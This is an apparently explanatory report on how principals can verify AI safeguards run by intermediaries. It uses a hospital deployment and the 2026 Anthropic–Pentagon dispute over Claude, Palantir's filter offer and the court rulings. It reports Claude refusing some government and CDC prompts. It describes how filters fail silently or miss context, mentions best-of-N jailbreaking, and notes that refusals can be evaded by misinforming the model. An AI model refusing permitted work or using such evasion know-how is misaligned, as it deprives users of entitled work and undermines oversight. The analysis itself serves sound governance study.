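# Verifying AI safeguards supplied by third parties whose interests differ from yours

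## Who supplies safeguards in an AI deployment chain, and why their interests differ

Most AI systems reach their users through a deployment chain of several firms. One trains the model, another runs it on its computers, a third builds it into a product, and the organisation that buys the product puts it to work. Safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures meant to prevent prohibited or harmful use, sit at various points along the chain. Examples include a filter that blocks some requests and a log that staff read for signs of misuse. The principal is the party whose limits or interests a safeguard should protect. It usually depends on an intermediary, another firm that supplies, runs or checks the safeguard and has costs and customers of its own. It is difficult for the principal to find out whether the intermediary did what it promised.

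Nobody has a full picture of these chains. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. They call an organisation upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and they call the recipient downstream. Many firms are both. The map leaves out private deals because it relies on public documents, and the terms on safeguards would probably be in private contracts.

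### One hospital and its suppliers

A hospital, the deployer, might buy a tool for summarising doctors' notes. A software firm, the integrator, built the tool on a model provider's language model, which it reaches through a cloud host. This is an ordinary arrangement. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals and found that 77% used generative AI in 2025. About 73% used it to document clinical encounters, and 85% of the adopters had tools from third-party developers.

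The model provider trains the model, including to refuse certain requests, and writes a policy on permitted uses. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an opinion piece that uses almost the same clinical example, also assigns general evaluation and documentation to the provider. The software firm is responsible for clinical validation, fine-tuning, human review and error monitoring. The provider cannot foresee every clinical use, and the software firm cannot easily find weaknesses already in the model.

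The cloud host filters and logs. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a filter that runs both the prompt and the model's answer through classifiers, separate models that sort text into categories. They grade hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on four levels of severity. The integrator, as the host's customer, can choose the level at which blocking starts, but only customers with Microsoft's approval can switch the filter off. The hospital is not the host's customer and may never learn which level the integrator chose.

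Logging arrangements can change within months. In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described checks on Amazon's model-hosting service as fully automated, with no human review of prompts or answers. By October, under newer terms in the same document, Amazon kept all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff could review whatever a classifier had flagged. A hospital's June record of who could read its prompts might therefore have been out of date by October.

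The integrator also writes standing instructions for the model, and the hospital has its own doctors read the summaries. Hospitals vary in how carefully they check beyond that. Among US hospitals that used machine learning in 2024, *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that 70.7% evaluated accuracy for all or most of their models, 56.9% looked for bias, and 58.1% evaluated and monitored models after introducing them. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Asgari and colleagues, who had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They found that 1.47% of sentences contained something with no basis in the source. They judged 44% of those errors serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment, which is about one sentence in 150 for the models and settings they tried.

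### Where the principal stands

A principal can stand upstream, downstream or outside the chain, and what it can see depends on which.

An upstream principal is typically a model provider whose usage limits other firms must enforce. Amazon copies each provider's software into accounts that the provider cannot enter. AWS's *Data protection* explains that the provider therefore cannot see the logs or the customers' prompts and answers. Anthropic may forbid a use of Claude but have no direct way to observe whether a customer on Amazon's service is breaking that rule. The 2026 dispute over Claude in US military systems, which involved a filter from the integrator Palantir, is another example.

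The hospital is a downstream principal. It relies on the provider's training and the host's filter, but usually has a contract with neither. *Fortress and Gatekeeper* (Chen and Anwar, 2026) calls this transitive trust, in which a customer trusts the firm it can see and so, in effect, trusts suppliers it neither chose nor observed. The paper's example is a November 2025 break-in at Mixpanel, an analytics firm that OpenAI used. The attacker exported names, email addresses and similar account data of OpenAI's customers. Mixpanel knew of the intrusion on November 9 and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on November 25. Nobody had breached OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI still had to notify its users, drop Mixpanel and review its other suppliers.

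Patients, regulators and insurers are outside the deployment chain. They have no contract with most of the firms in it and see mainly what those firms publish. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that such parties need reliable ways to verify that promised safeguards exist, and note that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of an evaluation or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

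One organisation can hold more than one position. The hospital is a principal in relation to its software supplier. It is an intermediary in relation to its patients, who depend on its doctors reading the summaries, and to the model provider, whose policy it must follow.

### Hidden action and the quiet year

Economists call the common difficulty hidden action, meaning conduct that affects the principal (here, the buyer) but that the principal cannot observe. It differs from hidden information, which concerns facts about a supplier that the buyer cannot verify when signing, such as its record of past incidents. A buyer can reduce hidden information by asking for credentials or warranties. Hidden action happens after signing, as when the supplier cuts its review team or postpones a filter update, and the standard remedy is monitoring. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic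 systems* (2025) gives the standard account, in which the party doing the work takes more risk than the principal would like because it does not bear the full consequences.

Monitoring a safeguard is harder than monitoring most purchases, because a good one produces nothing visible. A hospital quickly notices when a scanner breaks, but if it relies on a filter and hears of no incidents for a year, the filter may be working or may not have met anything it needed to block.

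A quiet year is weak evidence that the filter works. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hospital starts with even odds that the filter works perfectly or does nothing, that each year there is a 10% chance that something arrives which only a working filter would stop, and that the hospital would always notice a failure. A quiet year is then certain if the filter works and 90% likely if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the hospital's confidence should rise from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45), or about 53%. Five quiet years would bring it to 63%. If the hospital notices only some failures, it learns even less. Fifty deliberately prohibited test requests would show in an afternoon whether the filter works, provided that the hospital has permission to send them and the supplier treats test traffic like any other.

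### What a weak safeguard is worth

Some of the pressure to loosen safeguards is legitimate, because general-purpose filters can mistake ordinary medical text for harmful content. In *MedAlign* (2023), a study of questions about patient records, Microsoft's filter left 44 of 303 questions unanswered for at least one version of the model. A note about an infant's trouble with breastfeeding triggered it. Newer systems do better but still have the problem. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a clinical question-answering system in which the host's filter silently returned nothing in eleven cases and the model itself persistently refused eight more, all of them with sensitive clinical content. An integrator who loosens the filter after such failures may be serving the hospital well, even though the provider sees the change as weakening a safeguard.

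Sales are the most obvious of the less respectable gains. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it required customers to let it retain data for misuse monitoring, including customers who used Claude with zero data retention through its cloud partners. The Stack reported that the policy put enterprise customers off. Anthropic wanted both the safeguard and the sales. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a different arrangement for Fable 5.1, in which monitoring continues but the data sits in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic developed this with more than 100 customers, and a hospital has good reason not to want outsiders holding its patients' notes. But eligible customers received zero data retention until the new system was ready, and on Amazon's service that exemption runs to December 31, 2026. There will be no stored traffic from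 those customers to review for the exempt months.

The incentive to move quickly also works against safeguards. An integrator that skips a round of clinical validation ships earlier, and a hospital that skips staff training starts using the tool earlier. Terren (2025) argues in *Beyond Safe Models* that a technically sound model can do harm in an institution that rewards fast deployment over preparation.

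Human review also takes time and can reduce privacy, so some parties benefit from doing less of it. Microsoft lets approved customers with highly sensitive data opt out of human review of their traffic, but warns that detection may then be less accurate. The customer gains privacy and the host has fewer cases to read. In the hospital, the benefit of skipping review is more direct, because a doctor who checks every summary against the original notes loses much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

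Deniability is harder to document because a firm that keeps no logs has no evidence of its own lapses. A firm that never measures how many prohibited cases its filter misses can also truthfully report that it knows of none. Contracts also help firms maintain deniability. Amazon's terms make the customer responsible for its own and its users' inputs and for the outputs, so the host has less to lose from a bad answer than the hospital does.

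### When neglect pays

A simple inequality ties these gains to the risk of getting caught. Let c be what an intermediary saves in a year by neglecting a safeguard, p the chance that somebody discovers the neglect in that year, and L what the intermediary loses if they do. The expected loss is p times L, so neglect pays when

c > p × L, or equivalently when p < c / L.

If neglecting the safeguard saves the firm $200,000 a year and discovery would cost it $5 million in damages and lost contracts, then c / L is 0.04. The firm is better off financially neglecting the safeguard unless the chance of discovery exceeds 4% a year.

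L counts only the intermediary's own losses, so it includes harm to patients only to the extent that courts, regulators or customers make the firm pay for it. If the contract caps the firm's liability at $1 million and its customers stay, the threshold rises from 4% to 20%. The principal can raise L with penalties in the contract or raise p with inspections and tests.

The inequality is crude because it treats the firm as risk-neutral, considers only one year at a time, and leaves out that many firms maintain safeguards because their staff care about them. But a firm can neglect a safeguard without a cynical manager or any calculation. It can let a filter lapse because nobody complained, and complaints are unlikely if p is low.

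Longer chains lower p because a report of a fault has to be passed on at every step. Suppose the host has neglected its filter, creating a 30% chance in a given year that a harmful output slips through. Someone at the hospital recognises it as a fault half the time, and the integrator, when told, traces the fault to the host half the time. Then p is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%, and the expected loss is $375,000, so the host does better to maintain the filter. Now add a reseller between the integrator and the host that passes on half of the complaints it gets. With the same filter, harm and penalty, p falls to 3.75% and the expected loss to $187,500, which is less than the $200,000 the host saves by neglecting the filter.

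Information about risks is lost at each handover between firms. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), firms in a chain keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. Sometimes a firm does not know that it created a risk, and sometimes the risk arises only when two firms' components are combined. *Position is Power* (2025) gives an example of such a combination. Each organisation in the chain can add its own instructions to the model, often without the others knowing, so a hospital that gets a strange summary cannot tell whose instruction produced it. *When is AI "just another innovation"?* points out that a health organisation has limited ability to check for itself when vendors control the updates and the performance monitoring.

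A long chain can reduce L as well, because it is hard to hold any one firm responsible for all of a harm that several firms contributed to. Each firm's effort also depends on what it expects of the others. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this as a game between two firms.

### Existing, running and working

Someone who asks "Is there a safeguard?" may want to know whether it exists, whether it runs on every call to the model, or whether it works. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

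A safeguard's existence is the easiest thing to show about it. A contract, a certificate or a settings page is often enough. Chen and Anwar observe that the usual ways of checking suppliers show little more. A certificate describes the supplier's controls at one moment, firms seldom use their audit rights, and the supplier fills in the security questionnaire itself.

A safeguard also may not run on every call. If Microsoft's filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering". The response carries the usual success code, and only an error message in one field shows that no filtering took place. Microsoft advises developers to check that field, but an integrator that doesn't will pass the unfiltered answer along, and the doctor will see what looks like an ordinary summary. The filter also doesn't cover audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech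 into text. If the hospital's tool starts by transcribing a recording of the visit with such a model, that step runs without the filter.

A filter that runs on every call may still not work. Its miss rate is the share of prohibited cases it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of permitted cases it blocks. The *MedAlign* questions concerned false alarms. A worse possibility for the hospital is that the filter looks for the wrong thing. None of Microsoft's four main categories covers an invented symptom in a patient's summary. An optional detector flags text that the source documents don't support, but it works only in four regions and only with streamed output, meaning text that arrives piece by piece. So the filter could run on every call and perform as designed without stopping any of the errors that Asgari's team counted.

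A document can show that a filter exists. Showing that it ran takes a record for each call, from a source the principal has reason to believe, and showing that it works takes tests on cases whose right answer the tester already knows. All of this evidence goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because the model, the software around it and its users keep changing.

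### Four views on who should hold the safeguard

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some think the model provider should run the safeguard itself, because it knows the model best and would not have to rely on an intermediary's word. Others would give the safeguard to the firm closest to the use, because that firm can tell a breastfeeding note from a violation, and bind it by contract. A third group would leave the safeguards where they are and have independent auditors check the chain, which raises p. A fourth group puts little trust in any of the firms' reports and wants attestation, a statement signed by secure hardware that identifies exactly which program ran.

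## The 2026 dispute over safeguards on Claude in US military systems

The best-documented dispute over who should hold such a safeguard is between Anthropic and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). Anthropic wanted two limits on the military's use of Claude, while the Pentagon wanted no limits beyond the law. Other firms' systems stood between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The dispute ended up in court, where each side had to explain what it could and could not observe.

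### How Claude reached classified users

Claude reached users of classified systems through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and the Artificial Intelligence Platform of Palantir, a company that builds data-analysis software for governments, according to Albergotti (2026), *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, a report for the news site Semafor. Anthropic provided the model, Amazon hosted it, Palantir integrated it and the Pentagon deployed it. Claude was a modest part of what Palantir delivered. Albergotti puts a language model's usual share of a customised application at 10% to 20%, where it makes the program easier to use or helps to search data.

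These partnerships date from 2024, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened one of its two lawsuits. The first direct agreement with the Pentagon came in 2025, was worth up to $200 million and covered the design of a prototype. Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar agreements.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the safeguards on Claude in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). For the commercial version, Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs software that detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and requires users to accept a usage policy. The military used a separate version, Claude Gov, with weaker safeguards. Anthropic had trained it to refuse less. The monitor on Claude Gov scored prompts for risk but could not block anything,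 and Anthropic could not read the scores. The usage policy allowed some uses forbidden to civilian customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin called this policy a purely contractual limit, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

### Two limits and "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

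The following February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He objected to mass domestic surveillance because the law had not kept up with the technology. The US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. An "all lawful uses" clause would have allowed this, so no wording could satisfy both sides on that point unless one gave way.

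He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved, mostly because he thought current models were not reliable enough. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to improve them. He did not object to foreign intelligence work or to partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine.

The Pentagon saw the limits as a supplier's attempt to direct military operations. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. Michael treated this as a demand for an approval role in operations. Lin found no evidence that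 Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the usage policy.

Still, if the limits had exceptions, someone had to grant them, and a commander could reasonably dislike having to call a company in San Francisco before acting.

### The raid and a disputed conversation

In January 2026, US forces seized Nicolás Maduro, then the president of Venezuela. Albergotti reports that officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens through Palantir's platform, but that Claude played no meaningful role in the capture.

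At a regular check-in between Palantir and Anthropic soon after the raid, an Anthropic official discussed the operation with a senior Palantir executive. By Albergotti's account, the executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved of the use, was alarmed that it might resist such uses in future, and reported the conversation to the Pentagon. A senior Defense Department official told Albergotti about the report to the Pentagon, and several people briefed on the matter told him that it caused the rupture. An Anthropic spokesman called the account false and said the company had not raised the subject with any industry partner outside routine discussions of strictly technical matters.

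The evidence that later reached the court is thinner than either version. Michael declared that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, in a comment to a software vendor that supports military operations. Lin noted that the record did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, doubted the operation's legality or morality, or meant something else. Michael named no step Anthropic had taken to stop the use. Neither side disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company had no objection. An Anthropic executive probably did make some remark, but the account of its meaning depends on one Palantir executive's impression, which the public knows only at second hand.

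### The break in February

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. He refused on February 26.

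At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. About an hour later, Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that Hegseth's order had no statutory basis. On the same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which allowed use for all lawful purposes and added a technical "safety layer".

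The formal designation, dated March 3, rested on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts on March 9. Negotiations had not quite stopped by March 4, when Michael wrote to Amodei about new contract language, "I think we are very close here." The military also still relied extensively on Claude in early March, using it in Palantir's Maven system in the war with Iran, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*.

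### Palantir's offer of a filter

The same report describes a memo that Amodei sent to his staff after the break, which the technology news site The Information obtained and published. Amodei wrote that Palantir had offered both Anthropic and OpenAI a classifier, or some other machine learning system, that would supposedly block certain applications. Under this proposal, Anthropic would have supplied the model and stated the limits on its use, and Palantir, the integrator, would have run the filter that enforced them.

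Amodei thought the offer had little to do with enforcement. He said Palantir assumed that Anthropic's problem was unhappy employees, and that Anthropic needed something to placate them or to make what was happening "invisible to them".

In the memo's best-known line, Amodei described approaches of this kind as "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. The Decoder presents that as a verdict on OpenAI's safety layer, but he presumably thought much the same of Palantir's blocking classifier, which is a similar measure. He called the figure a general sense, and his main reason was that a model cannot determine whose data it is reading or whether a human is involved.

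The memo is one party's account, and Amodei wrote it within hours of losing the Pentagon's business to a rival. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he soon apologised for its tone and said that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". It is unclear whether that statement covers what he wrote about Palantir. The memo also does not show how a Palantir filter would have performed for anyone else, because OpenAI is reportedly not working with Palantir on its Pentagon business.

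Even so, there is reason to doubt the arrangement whatever Palantir's motives were. Palantir's customer was the Pentagon, which had insisted that no lawful use be off limits, and Albergotti reports that Palantir declines as a matter of principle to control how the US government uses its technology. The filter would have blocked uses that the Pentagon wanted to keep available. A strict filter would have lost Palantir goodwill and perhaps business, while a loose one would have hurt it only if Anthropic had found out, and Anthropic could not see into the systems where the filter would run. In the earlier inequality, c was substantial and p was close to zero.

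After deployment, Anthropic could not have told whether Palantir's filter was excellent or useless. Palantir might have built an excellent one, since it had a partnership with Anthropic to protect and its engineers may have wanted the filter to work. The offer would have been more useful if it had included a right to test the filter on prohibited cases, or regular counts, from a source Anthropic had reason to trust, of what the filter blocked.

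### What Anthropic could see

To win in court, Anthropic had to show that it could not sabotage Claude once the military had it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on April 22 with the federal appeals court in Washington, argues that when Claude was running in classified systems, Anthropic had no access to it, could not see how the military used it, and had no technical means to disable or change it. The brief adds that Anthropic could not operate or read any classifier or other monitoring system there, and could influence the model's behaviour only before deployment. Axios' *Anthropic*, a news report on the filing, summed this up as having no "kill switch".

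Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down its control, so its claim needs support from other sources. Lin recorded that the government offered no evidence against the claim and eventually conceded the point. AWS also tells its customers that model providers cannot enter the accounts where their models run, which is consistent with the claim.

The same facts meant that Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon was keeping to its limits. If an analyst had used Claude to sift bulk records on Americans, the company would have received no log or alert. It could have learned of a breach from a journalist, a whistleblower or a partner that chose to tell it, but not from any source it controlled. In defending itself against the charge of sabotage, Anthropic in effect admitted that it had been relying on the Pentagon's word.

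This may explain why a few words became so important in the negotiations. According to the leaked memo, the Pentagon offered near the end to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Amodei wrote that this phrase exactly matched the case that worried Anthropic most, and the company refused. Anthropic had little protection on this point besides the contract, so ambiguous wording would have left it with very little.

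A promise can have some effect even if no one outside can verify it. Pentagon lawyers read contracts, officials worry about leaks, and a clear prohibition gives a reluctant employee something to cite when objecting. The Pentagon's resistance suggests that it expected the limits to constrain it somewhat, although it may have been defending the principle that suppliers should not set terms for the military.

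Talking to its partner Palantir was one of the few ways Anthropic could learn how the military was using Claude. Whatever the official said in January, the Pentagon later used the conversation as evidence that Anthropic was a risk. In his March 2 memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use that their contract plainly permitted. A provider that sees this will probably ask its integrators fewer questions, which will lower p further.

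### The buyer's worry

The Pentagon was also a principal, depending on a model that it had not trained and could not inspect, from a company that disagreed with it about what the model should do. Albergotti describes military planners who feared relying on a firm like Palantir and then discovering during an operation that a supplier's rule stood in the way.

In his memorandum, Michael warned more strongly that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during combat, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". On March 17 he told the court that this was reasonably likely. By March 24 he no longer made the claim and wrote instead about the risk in model updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

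The Pentagon could check its concern much more easily than Anthropic could check its own. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone may use it. Testers give the model prompts that resemble its intended tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests. Lin found nothing in the record to explain why the tests would miss a planted fault.

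A model can handle every tested request and still refuse one that nobody thought to test, and no test suite covers everything that happens in a war. In 2025 Claude had declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to resolve the problem. But an outside buyer cannot rule out every such refusal in advance, and the government conceded that this would be true of any supplier's model.

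Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, makes the best case for the Pentagon that does not involve sabotage. He argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty simply by reserving control over lawful military uses of a product that missions depend on. A commander who does not know whether a tool will work has to plan as if it might not, even if the vendor acts in good faith.

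Albergotti compares the dispute to the sale of fighter jets, where a manufacturer may warn that a plane becomes unreliable beyond a certain G-force but does not ask for a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. The comparison is fairly good for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic's objection was largely that Claude would make mistakes, so the Pentagon could hear the warning and take the risk itself. It works less well for surveillance, because the people at risk are citizens outside the contract, who would have no way to discover that the military had ignored the warning.

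### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin had suspended the government's measures in March. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The statute before her, Section 3252, defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read this as aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. In their brief to the other court, Anthropic's lawyers had made the related argument that a real saboteur would have accepted the contract without complaint and then quietly subverted the Pentagon's systems.

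She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Much of her reasoning about motive rested on the government's conduct, as it had threatened to declare Anthropic essential, told the company that a deal was close, and later discussed working with it on a new model, Mythos.

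Pentagon rules require the under secretary for intelligence to prepare the risk assessment for such a designation. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the disputed contract with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over assessments of AI suppliers after a reorganisation. His assessment was the only analysis of whether the supplier was dangerous, so anyone relying on it depended on someone negotiating against that supplier.

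Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy anything, and it could still choose another supplier or lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit heard the challenge under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. At the hearing on May 19, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined.

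The statute's wording explains part of the difference from Lin's result. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority reasoned that this act covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions "or otherwise manipulate" it. Katsas held that manipulating a product does not require a bad motive. Under this reasoning, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by training it not to do certain things. The question was therefore "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The judges said they had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions and no quarrel with the conclusions in the California case.

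The majority accepted the Pentagon's factual concerns almost entirely. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the opinion cited tasks Claude had refused to perform for government users and the dispute over its use in an overseas operation. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" because Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contract through training.

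The two courts considered different layers of the same safeguards. Lin focused on the usage policy, which Anthropic could not enforce once the model was deployed. Katsas focused on training, which still affects the model after deployment without further access. Both descriptions can be correct, but the courts disagree about motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against speech, while Katsas found that it had excluded a supplier for refusing a contract term the government considered essential.

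The appeals ruling is awkward for a provider that wants to keep limits on a model inside someone else's systems. The provider cannot detect a breach of a contractual limit, and a filter depends on whoever runs it. Training is the only measure the provider can apply by itself, but under the majority's reading, the Pentagon can treat training that conflicts with what it wants as grounds for exclusion. The ruling does not prohibit such training, and a buyer that agrees to a restriction has no reason to object to it. But a provider in a dispute with the Pentagon now has more to lose by building its limits into the model than by only writing them into a contract.

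Henderson objected that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that an American company openly building safety restrictions into its products was a different matter. She wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels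 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do for it, while other federal agencies can still use Claude.

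## The view that the model provider should run the safeguard itself

Once Claude was running on classified systems, other parties controlled every safeguard except its training. The obvious remedy is for the model provider to run the safeguard itself. It then doesn't have to ask an integrator whether the filter ran, or consider what the integrator gains by saying yes. The chance of discovering that an integrator neglected the filter, which was close to zero for Palantir's proposed filter, no longer matters because the integrator isn't responsible for running it.

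The provider may also notice misuse that no single customer could. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains why the company wants to keep 30 days of traffic to its strongest models. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Each may look like a stray bad request, and the attack is visible only when the requests are viewed together. Espionage and extortion campaigns can be spread out in the same way. A provider that receives traffic from every channel can connect these requests and change its filter as soon as it learns of a new trick.

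Having the provider run the safeguard helps only when the safeguard enforces the provider's own limits. If a hospital wants to know whether a filter protects its patients, the provider is another intermediary with sales to protect, and the hospital still has to take its word.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, 2026, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, includes part of the contract and the company's case for it. OpenAI prohibited using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It argued that other labs had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work, and that its own limits were easier to enforce because several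 layers of protection backed them.

OpenAI runs the model only in the cloud and does not install it on edge devices, meaning computers in the field such as those aboard a drone. The Pentagon therefore has no copy to put into a weapon, so OpenAI can rule out that use without monitoring anyone. Requests also have to reach servers where OpenAI's own software can inspect them. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff before the deal that he would ask for a contract covering any use except those that were unlawful or "unsuited to cloud deployments".

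OpenAI runs filters on those servers and can update them as it sees fit. It says the filters will help it to "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". With them, OpenAI can check the wording of requests and answers and, if it keeps records, look for patterns across many of them. Anthropic had nothing comparable for Claude Gov.

OpenAI also has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government's users, and cleared safety researchers "in the loop". A person familiar with the plans told Axios that OpenAI wanted such researchers to track how the military was using the technology. These cleared employees can learn things that aren't in the prompts, such as what a project is for or who acts on the output. They are presumably also the only OpenAI employees who could read a classified prompt that a filter had flagged.

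The contract gives OpenAI a standard to check against and a right to terminate, but doesn't help it find a breach. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes". It forbids the Pentagon from letting the system independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It also forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On March 2, after a backlash from employees and the public, the parties amended the contract to say that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The amendment also covers personal data that the government buys. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

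Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI, which wanted both the contract and a good reputation. If the arrangement works as described, though, OpenAI can see much more than Anthropic could.

### What a filter can observe

The main objection, which Amodei made in the leaked memo, is that a filter can check only text, while the limits concern circumstances that the text may not show.

Suppose an analyst pastes in a table of phone locations and asks which phones were at two given addresses on the same night. If the military collected the table abroad, this is ordinary foreign intelligence work. If a data broker sold it and the phones belong to Americans, it is the surveillance that both companies wanted to prevent. The filter can receive the same text in both cases.

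A filter that blocks some share q of such requests will therefore block the same share of lawful and prohibited ones. Its miss rate is 1 − q and its false-alarm rate is q, so the two always add up to 1. The Pentagon would get the same result by blocking requests at random with probability q. A better classifier would not help, because the input doesn't contain the information needed to tell lawful requests from prohibited ones.

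Some prohibited requests will be recognizable, for instance because the table contains street names in Ohio. If 30% are, and lawful requests never look like them, a good filter can catch that 30% without any false alarms. For the other 70%, OpenAI has to choose between letting everything through and blocking lawful work that looks identical.

The same problem arises with weapons. A model asked to rank possible targets produces the same list whether an officer reads it and decides or a program passes it straight to a launcher. A model also can't detect whether the people in a dataset consented to its use. According to The Decoder, Amodei's example contrasted company data that customers had handed over willingly with data "bought in sketchier ways".

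The model could ask the user, but the answer would be more text from the same person. Amodei wrote that getting around a model's refusals was often "as easy as just misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing". A user who wants to break the rules can also delete the street names, so the 30% would probably shrink once people learned what the filter detected.

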